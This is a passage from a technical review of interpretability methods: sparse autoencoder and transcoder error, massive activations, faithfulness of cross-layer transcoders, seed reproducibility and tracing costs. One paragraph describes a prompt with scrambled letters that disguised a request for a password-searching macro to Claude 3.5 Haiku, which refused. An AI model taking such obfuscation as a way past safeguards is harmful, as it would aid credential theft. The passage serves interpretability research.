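Adding a skip connection, a learned linear map directly from the MLP block's input to its output, also reduced the error of transcoders. The map takes over the roughly linear part of the block's work and leaves the features to represent the rest. It has no features, so the part it carries has no labels. But because the map is linear, a trace can pass through it, whereas a trace has to stop at an error node.

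### When one direction dominates the score

FVU can hide a large error because it weights every direction by its variance. In many models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. These massive activations are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of their content. The values are so large that most of the variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

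If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

"Content" here means everything outside PC1. SAEs usually reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there would be so costly in training. The first part is then close to zero, which leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

Suppose w₁ is 0.9 and the reported FVU is 0.05. The error on the content is then about 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, so an SAE reported to explain 95% of the total variance explains only about half of the variance outside PC1.

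The shortcut assumes that the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly. If the SAE left 2% of PC1's variance unexplained, the content error in this example would be (0.05 − 0.018) / 0.1 = 0.32. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, PC1 contributed less than 0.3% of the total error, and the shortcut was accurate to within 0.2%.

Their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. Across the models they measured, the SAEs left 12–33% of the content variance unexplained. These SAEs were small, with four times as many features as the activation has entries, so larger ones might do better. Public dictionaries have the same problem, though less severely. For Gemma Scope 2, FVU outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the total FVU. In some other public collections, normalising the activations greatly reduced the difference.

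Leaving out the first token solves the problem only for some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

A dominant direction also distorts rankings of feature importance. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and contributes (8, 0) to an activation. An SAE can rebuild this contribution exactly by giving a strength of 5 to each of two features with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), because their second entries cancel. Another training run could rebuild it from (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). TopK training favors neither pair.

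Ablating the first feature of the first pair changes the reconstruction to (4, −3). This halves the PC1 signal and adds a contribution of −3 in a direction that previously had none. The added contribution seems to cause most of the harm. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature outside PC1, and this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

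The features with the largest ablation effects can therefore be accidents of a particular training run. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 expected in a random selection of 50. Researchers who choose features for a circuit by their ablation effects could end up studying these accidents.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. Most of the error that PC1 had hidden therefore remained.

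### What the error contains

The error could be ordinary features that the dictionary was too small to learn, or something that sparse features can't represent well. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by testing how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation.

To see why this is informative, suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular features,

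h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂

where d₁ and d₂ have length 1. If the SAE has learned only d₁ and reconstructs it exactly, its error is a₂d₂. We can calculate this from h by taking the dot product with d₂ and multiplying d₂ by the result, which is a linear operation. A missing linear feature therefore leaves an error that is linearly predictable, at least when it doesn't overlap much with other features. An error that arises because a feature fell just below the activation cutoff depends on h in a more complicated way.

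Engels and colleagues fitted the linear map on 150,000 activations from each model they studied (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and tested it on about 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear map predicted the squared length of the error better, explaining 70–95% of its variance.

The predictable share fell as dictionaries grew, as we would expect if larger dictionaries learn some of the missing features. To measure what was left, the researchers added the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and calculated the FVU of the sum, which they call the nonlinear FVU. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0.

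The following invented numbers show the pattern:

| | Total FVU | Predictable share of the error | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | 0.30 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Large dictionary | 0.20 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The larger dictionary removes two-thirds of the linear part and none of the nonlinear part. If this trend continues, further growth can remove at most another 0.05. The fitted curves for Gemma 2 9B suggest a slightly worse limit, because the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linearly predictable error would remain even in a very large dictionary. This would help explain the permanent term in the scaling law for GPT-4, although both results depend on extrapolation.

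Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. If a graph has large error nodes at a particular word, a bigger dictionary may shrink them somewhat, but that word will probably remain one of the hardest to trace.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately, and its features were less interpretable. This supports the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE hadn't learned. But the nonlinear part still affects the model's performance. When they inserted the two parts into the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

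A weak encoder explains only a little of the nonlinear error. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, reconstruction improved but the nonlinear error barely fell. It fell more when they predicted the activation from the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model. Some of what one SAE misses is therefore available in the features of earlier ones, which is an argument for dictionaries that span several layers.

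The missing part may be linearly predictable without consisting of nameable features. A linear map could also predict a dense component present at every token, or a group of directions that carry meaning only together. The split is therefore a better guide to what a larger dictionary might remove than to what people might eventually understand.

### Replacing every MLP block

The measurements above mostly replace one activation at a time. In a replacement model, each transcoder also receives the errors of earlier ones. Let x be the real input to an MLP block, and let δ be the distortion from earlier replacements. If y is the real block and ŷ is the transcoder's version of it, the error in the output is

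ŷ(x + δ) − y(x) = [ŷ(x + δ) − ŷ(x)] + [ŷ(x) − y(x)]

The second bracket is the ordinary reconstruction error, which FVU measures. The first bracket is the error inherited from earlier layers. The usual training does nothing to keep this error small, because the transcoder learns only from undistorted inputs. The inherited error also changes where attention heads attend, since the replacement model recomputes its attention weights.

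The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The top token of the replacement model built from it matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, even with 235 active features per token.

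Small errors in each layer can add up to this much disagreement. The 18-layer model has no MLP block in its first layer, so the CLT replaces 17 blocks. If each replacement independently left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 together would leave it unchanged 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

The choice of prompts also affects the 50% figure. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts that resembled pretraining text, then kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to exclude tokens that were too easy to be interesting. Swapping the top two tokens takes a change of about 0.15 in the difference between their logits if their probabilities are 35% and 30%, but about 5.3 if they are 99% and 0.5%.

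Removing confident predictions therefore makes the test harder, while removing incorrect ones probably makes it easier, because the model is often unsure when it is wrong. The 50% figure is the agreement rate on correct, moderately uncertain predictions, and the rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports much higher agreement for Qwen3-0.6B, at 98.7%. Its replacement model used per-layer transcoders, which normally reconstruct less well than a CLT. But the test prompts were very different, and came from a system that stores facts about a user. Each asked the model to extract a fact, decide how to update the stored facts or answer a question from them. Every prompt ended partway through a line of structured output. For the update task, the next token had to begin ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

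A replacement model can make substantial errors and still predict the right token when there are so few plausible continuations. The test was also small, with 50 prompts for each of three tasks. The 98.7% for Qwen3-0.6B is 148 matches out of 150, and the 97.3% for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models is 146.

It is also unclear what the test measured, because the paper's definition of its local replacement model includes error terms, and its description of the test doesn't specify whether the researchers removed them. With the error terms and the original attention weights in place, the two models would agree exactly, apart from rounding. The average KL divergence between their output probabilities was 0.0004, which would be surprisingly small if 28 transcoders had run without any correction.

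The paper uses the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason it found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model. This argument is weak even if the test left out the error terms, because the transcoders don't have to capture every step that leads to the right token for the model to choose it. The 98.7% and 50% figures don't show which replacement model is better, since the two groups tested different models on different prompts.

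### What error nodes do in circuits

Because errors build up in this way, researchers add them back when they trace a particular prompt. This makes the activations exact however bad the predictions are. But the errors remain unexplained, because the graph records only their values and not how the model computed them.

In the real model, the error also depends on earlier computation. If the results for SAEs carry over to transcoders, a linear map could predict a good part of the error from the activation, so changing an earlier feature would change the error in a partly predictable way. The local replacement model leaves this out because it holds the error constant.

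Error nodes can be essential to a circuit, as Marks and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Informal follow-up experiments on Gemma 2 2B used sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the error nodes at the last word with their average values in all but the final two layers cut faithfulness to 0.13, where 1 means the full model's performance. Restoring the 25 most influential features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths raised it to roughly 0.8.

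This suggests that the model needs the earlier errors to compute those features. The errors might contain features that the dictionaries lack, or features that the model builds over several layers and that aren't recognisable yet. But removing the errors also gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, and they may fail for that reason alone. However, the errors do seem to carry information about the subject, because replacing an error node with its value from a sentence whose subject differed in number (singular instead of plural, or the reverse) pushed the model towards the other verb form.

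Comparisons with random changes are less clear. Engels and colleagues report Gurnee's earlier finding that inserting an SAE's reconstruction raised a model's loss more than a random change of the same length did. Later researchers found that this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be damaging simply because they lie in directions the model uses, even if they carry nothing specific to the prompt.

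In some graphs, error nodes hide almost everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, partly scrambling the letters to disguise the request's purpose. The model refused, and refusal-related features were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model recognised the request as harmful. They think the CLT probably did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often similarly unusual, so error nodes may be most common in some of the cases researchers most want to explain.

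## Do the traced features and paths reflect the model's own computation?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still misrepresent the model's computation. Many sets of features can rebuild the same activation, and a transcoder can predict an MLP block's output without following the block's steps. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal these problems, so researchers look for them with artificial data, deliberately weakened dictionaries and interventions on the original model.

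### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tests SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. These features are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of about 20 of them at random strengths. Each SAE has exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so its settings match the data, which nobody can guarantee for a real model.

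In the simplest setting, where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. So did Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries are nested so that small groups of features have to give a usable reconstruction on their own. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

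In a more realistic setting, the most common features were thousands of times as common as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common. A trace that depends on a rare concept may therefore have no suitable feature to pass through, even if the average reconstruction is good.

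A rough calculation shows how the wrong directions can reconstruct so much. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the process on the remainder, about 0.88²⁰ ≈ 8% of the squared length is left after 20 steps. None of these directions needs to be related to how we built the activation. An SAE can't search step by step like this, but it can adjust its directions during training.

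The researchers suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active features for every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. On real activations, however, TopK SAEs were about as hard to tell from random baselines as the other types.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

For these baselines, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but kept one component of each SAE at or near its random starting values. If a test can detect features that an SAE learned from the model, fully trained SAEs should do much better on it than these baselines.

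They used three tests besides reconstruction. One scores automatic explanations of the features. In probing, a simple classifier has to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the strength of a single feature, and guessing scores 0.5. In editing, they change features to make the model believe, for example, that Paris is in Japan, while its other beliefs about Paris stay the same. The score averages success at both parts. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

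| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder vectors kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder vectors fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder vectors fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations of features were also about as accurate for the SAE in the second row (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

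The result in the second row is less surprising given that this SAE wasn't fully random and still had plenty of room to learn. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A vector of length 1 can meet this limit by combining 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, so it can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature the model might use. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the available 0.6 to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681, which is harder to explain by what the SAE learned.

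SAEs with a completely random component did clearly worse at reconstruction. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs significantly beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore finds something, but the usual tests are poor at measuring how much. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 on editing, and every baseline scored at least 0.49.

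A node in a graph can therefore have a clear label and respond sensibly to an edit without being a unit the model itself uses. These tests didn't include transcoders, so we don't know how well the nodes of attribution graphs would do against similar baselines.

### Features that are too narrow or have holes

Features can also be real but divide the model's concepts unhelpfully. In feature splitting, the dictionary has several narrow features where a person would expect one general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also tended to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) got larger.

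Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether a path generalises. If two prompts lead to "during" through different features, the model may have two mechanisms, or it may have one that the dictionary splits into separate features. Grouping the features into a supernode hides the difference, and someone has to decide that they belong together. A smaller dictionary would have more general features but miss more of the computation.

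In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Suppose the model represents New York as c + n, where c is a direction for US cities, n is a perpendicular direction for New York, and both have length 1. An SAE could use a city feature and a New York feature, each with a strength of 1. It could also leave the city feature inactive and use a single New York feature with decoder vector (c + n)/√2 and a strength of √2. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the total strength falls from 2 to 1.41. Penalizing either quantity therefore favours absorption.

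Suppose a later feature reads the direction c. It receives the same input of 1 in both cases, but after absorption the graph attributes all of it to the New York feature. A reader might conclude that the model relies on a memorised fact about New York, when it uses the same representation for every US city. Ablating the New York feature wouldn't expose the mistake, because doing so also removes c.

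### Different training runs

If an SAE finds the model's own features, another SAE trained on the same data should find them too. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that such SAEs agree more on subspaces than on individual features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that the features that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds.

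Two runs can learn different features if the data don't determine which directions to use within a subspace. For example, one run might represent points on a map by how far north and east they are, while another uses north-east and north-west. Both represent the same positions but share no feature. A path through the whole subspace could then be reproducible even if the individual nodes in it are not, which fits Li's finding that two runs can encode similar connections but produce different graphs. Unstable features can still be important. In models with massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that most of the features with the largest ablation effects had no close match in another run.

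Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data makes features more reproducible. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one's features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately. A feature had a consistent partner if both matchings chose the same feature, and it counted as shared if both cosines were also at least 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, they found:

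| SAE | Training tokens | Consistent partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Consistent pairing is weak evidence that two features have the same meaning. In one pair with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with an average above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

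More data helps, but these percentages don't measure agreement between seeds. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement may come from the shared start, and independent runs would agree less. The comparison also doesn't test whether two SAEs each trained on 500 million tokens would match.

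Other measures hardly depended on the amount of data. Reconstructions from the smaller runs were often close to those of the 500-million-token SAE. Absorption didn't consistently decrease with more data, and in many settings it was lower in the smaller runs. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has trained long enough for its individual features to be reproducible.

### A two-step computation drawn as one step

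A CLT could connect features wrongly even if every feature were right. Its features can write to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, so a feature in an early layer can supply a result that the original model computes later from intermediate steps. A small network with two MLP blocks shows why training can favour this shortcut.

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to output 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The first block checks each pair:

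e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second block combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, which makes i equal to 1. Each input and each of the five computed values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and we know exactly how the network works.

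A faithful CLT needs five features, one for each of e, f, g, h and i. The first four read the inputs, and the fifth reads their outputs. But a CLT can also use a lookup table, with one feature for each of the 12 input combinations in which at least one pair differs. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1), for instance, reads (a − b + c − d)/4. This value is 1 for that combination and at most 0.5 for any other, so a JumpReLU threshold of 0.75 keeps the feature inactive on the others. The feature writes e and g to the first block's output and i directly to the second's.

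Both versions reproduce the two blocks exactly on all 16 possible inputs. With the usual CLT penalty, λ tanh(c‖D‖z), and c = 1, they compare as follows:

| CLT | Features | Average number active | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, as in the network | 5 | 1.25 | 0.95λ |
| One-step lookup table | 12 | 0.75 | 0.62λ |

The lookup table needs more features but uses fewer at a time, so training favors it whenever the dictionary is large enough. CLTs trained on this network with enough pressure for sparsity do learn a lookup table, though a more compact one. It has eight features, all in the first layer, and no features are active in the second.

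An attribution graph of the lookup table would show the inputs connected directly to the answer. We can expose the error by erasing e, f, g and h from the residual stream between the two blocks. This makes i fall to 0 in the original network, but i stays at 1 in the lookup table because it never depended on those values.

Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because the second block's output has to come from a feature in the second layer. However, that feature could still read a, b, c and d from the stream instead of e, f, g and h. Training each layer separately makes skipped steps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

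Two methods can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Repeated addition and long multiplication give the same products, for example, but someone who wants to know how a calculator works needs to know which one it uses. One objection is that the lookup table is a good account of this task, since a single MLP block could solve it. On this view, an explanation is unfaithful only if it makes wrong predictions, so the fair test is to compare the CLT with the network on inputs other than 1 and −1. The erasure test supports the distinction between methods, because the CLT wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention even though its outputs match the network's on all 16 inputs.

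### Do CLTs skip steps in real models?

The evidence from language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, CLTs had far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, often over three times as many, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token's logit came from CLT features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions were spread over all layers.

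A CLT's active features should concentrate somewhat in early layers, since a CLT is meant to replace a chain of repeated features with the first one. But Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer TopK rule moved active features towards the middle layers, so the concentration isn't universal.

Different transcoders can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". Graphs from per-layer transcoders include features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines grammar with memory. The CLT graph has no corresponding features, and the prediction depends mainly on features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model only remembers the text. Suppressing the verb-list features makes the model predict "selling" instead, and similar changes occur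 in an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. These results favour the first account. But the two dictionaries also came from different training projects, so the difference may not be due to the CLT design alone.

### Comparing interventions in the two models

Anthropic tested paths more broadly by intervening on its 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores in the attribution graphs, which take into account all the paths between two features. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edges or its strength did. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which effects are larger, though a rank correlation doesn't test whether they predict the size of each effect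 correctly.

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared all the resulting activation changes. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one vector leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the other's squared length unexplained. An error of 0.4 is close to this minimum, so after one layer the replacement model's changes are about the right size and most of the error is in their direction.

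The differences grow with each layer. The predicted direction of the change becomes less accurate gradually, but the predicted size can become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they made the errors in size worse and those in direction slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the normalisation denominators constant causes much of the error in size. In the original model, a larger activation is divided by a larger number, which limits the effect of a change.

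In the case studies, the researchers used a less strict test. They usually changed a whole supernode, checked only whether later features moved in the expected direction, and reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. This can confirm that a group of features plays roughly the role the graph gives it, but it provides much less support for individual edges, especially those that link distant layers.

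### Tracing a mechanism that researchers already know

The interpretability company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism others had already worked out. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown that certain MLP neurons lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones.

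Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, built a graph for this prompt and selected the features with the most direct influence on the ten most likely tokens. It then varied the starting year and recorded which years each feature promoted. Several features were clearly related to larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without the specialised experiments used in the original study.

But individual features didn't always make the same comparison as the neurons. One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11. The last two look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison. One influential feature promoted small numbers.

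Goodfire examined each feature's contribution separately, so these features could still add up to a correct comparison. It also selected them from a single prompt, which favours features specialised for years near 11. Selecting features over many starting years, as Hanna and colleagues did with neurons, might have given a cleaner result. Narrow features could come from feature splitting or from a shortcut past intermediate steps, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

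The graph also led to a feature that the known mechanism doesn't include. It promotes even years when the starting year is odd, and in ordinary text it responds just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". The feature could be a real part of the computation that the earlier study missed, or an artifact of the CLT. Ablating it in GPT-2 across many prompts would help decide which.

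### Does the model need individual features?

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* covers the simplest features, which respond to a single word and its variants. The researchers ablated such features in every layer of five models, using two SAE collections for two of the models, and measured the logit of the feature's word. In 178 of 208 layers, this logit fell significantly more than when they ablated comparable features of other kinds.

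The researchers chose features whose decoder vectors were close to a word's embedding, which partly explains this result. Gemma 2 uses the same word vectors for input and output, so removing such a feature lowers the word's logit almost automatically. To test whether this explained the whole effect, the researchers compared the features with others that were similarly close to an embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

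Most of the effects were small. Removing a feature for a proper noun lowered the word's logit by 0.07 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers and digits had an average effect of 0.52. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in late layers had the largest effects on the output, while ablations in early layers disturbed the intermediate layers more.

Calling a feature "necessary" is also too strong if other features can compensate for its removal. The researchers checked the word's rank among all possible tokens using the activation just after the ablation. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features in the two Llama-based models and 62–71% in Gemma 2. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained, but the SAE collections differed along with the models, so the models themselves could be responsible.

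A comparison within one model gives better evidence that the choice of SAE matters. In Gemma 3 1B, ablations had significant effects in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs but in only 9 of 26 with Google's JumpReLU SAEs. A feature's importance in a trace therefore depends partly on the SAE it comes from. These tests cover only features for single words, and features for abstract concepts could be more or less redundant.

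### Which failures could better training fix?

More data or a better training procedure might fix a failure if the faithful solution has a lower training loss than the unfaithful one, but if the unfaithful solution has the lower loss, better training will only make the failure more consistent. Absorption and skipped steps both lower the loss in the examples above, so fixing them requires a different objective or architecture.

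One proposal for CLTs is to penalise the sum of a feature's decoder lengths across layers, which removes the discount for writing to many layers. The tanh function limits the effect, because a feature that writes strongly to several layers already has a penalty close to the maximum of λ. In the small network, the lookup table's average penalty rises only from 0.62λ to 0.63λ, still far below 0.95λ. In an informal trial on Qwen3, the spread of active features over the layers also changed little.

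Limiting each feature's output to the next few layers would prevent long jumps, though not short ones. It would also bring back some of the repeated features that CLTs were designed to merge. A path made of repeated features is easier to break, because the trace stops if the dictionary lacks any one of them.

The disagreement between seeds probably has more than one cause. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features under certain conditions, including that only one set of features minimises the loss. They also find that more data removes some of the disagreement. But if several dictionaries have the same loss, runs can still learn different ones however much data they use.

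The poor recovery of artificial features is harder to classify. TopK succeeded on the same data, so the data contained enough information to recover them. But even with the right directions, it is hard for the encoder to tell which features are active. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features together produce a false signal of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 in each inactive one. Among more than 3,000 inactive features, several dozen will by chance seem as strong as an active feature of strength 1. A dictionary with the wrong directions might therefore reconstruct the data as well as the true one, in which case the objective would be at fault.

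Ameisen and colleagues suggest training directly for agreement between mechanisms. In the small network, this could mean erasing e, f, g and h during training and penalising the CLT if its output then differs from the network's. The lookup table would get all four inputs where both pairs differ wrong, while the two-step version would make no errors.

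## What does tracing cost as models grow?

To trace predictions in a new model, researchers first run it on a large amount of text, store or stream the activations, and train dictionaries on them. They do this once per model, but each prompt they want to explain needs its own graph, and someone has to label the graph's features and read it.

A hypothetical model with 60 layers and activations of 8,192 entries would have about 48 billion parameters, since a standard transformer layer of that width has about 12 × 8,192² weights. A third of each layer's weights are in attention and the rest are in the MLP block.

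### Running the model and storing its activations

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running the hypothetical model on 3 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The running time depends heavily on the software.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. This would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire gives as an example of a naive approach. Goodfire instead adapted software designed to serve models to many users and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Ten such machines finished the job in six hours. The text already existed, so the model could process many tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one.

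Even after compression, the activations from that one layer took up 33 terabytes. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs the input and output of every MLP block. For the hypothetical model, that is 60 × 2 × 8,192 numbers per token, or about 2 megabytes at two bytes per number. The activations for three billion tokens would take up about 5.9 petabytes.

Storing this much data can still be cheaper than running the model again. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also lets researchers train several dictionaries on the same activations. Streaming makes more sense when disk space is short or the training settings are already chosen. The disks also have to be fast, since training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed meant reading more than a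 gigabyte per second.

### Counting a dictionary's parameters

Suppose a model has L layers, activations of d entries and N features per layer. Each feature has one encoder vector of d numbers, so the encoders have L·N·d parameters. In per-layer transcoders, the decoders also have L·N·d parameters.

A CLT feature at layer ℓ writes to that layer and all later ones, so it has L − ℓ + 1 decoder vectors. Adding these up over the layers gives L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2, so the decoders have N·d·L(L + 1)/2 parameters. For the hypothetical model with 100,000 features per layer, the totals are:

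| Dictionary | Encoders | Decoders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 49 billion | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 49 billion | 1.50 trillion | 1.55 trillion |

The CLT is about 32 times as large as the model it explains. For a model with L layers, a CLT has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, or nearly 16 times as many at 60 layers. Standard 32-bit training stores each parameter's value, its gradient and two running averages. For the CLT, these take up 25 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 300 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

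Training takes about six operations per parameter per token if the software doesn't exploit sparsity. This rule closely matches Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for CLTs on two open models, so the last row of the table applies it to the hypothetical model. The GPU hours are calculated for hardware running at 50% of its maximum speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
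|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| Hypothetical, 60 layers | 6 million | 3 billion | 2.8 × 10²² | about 15,500 |

Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes 18 times as many operations for the larger Gemma model as for the smaller one. The larger model's CLT is trained on three times as many tokens and has 2.5 times as many features, each with about 2.4 times as many parameters because the model is wider and deeper. For the hypothetical model, training the CLT takes nearly 100 times as many operations as running the model to collect the activations.

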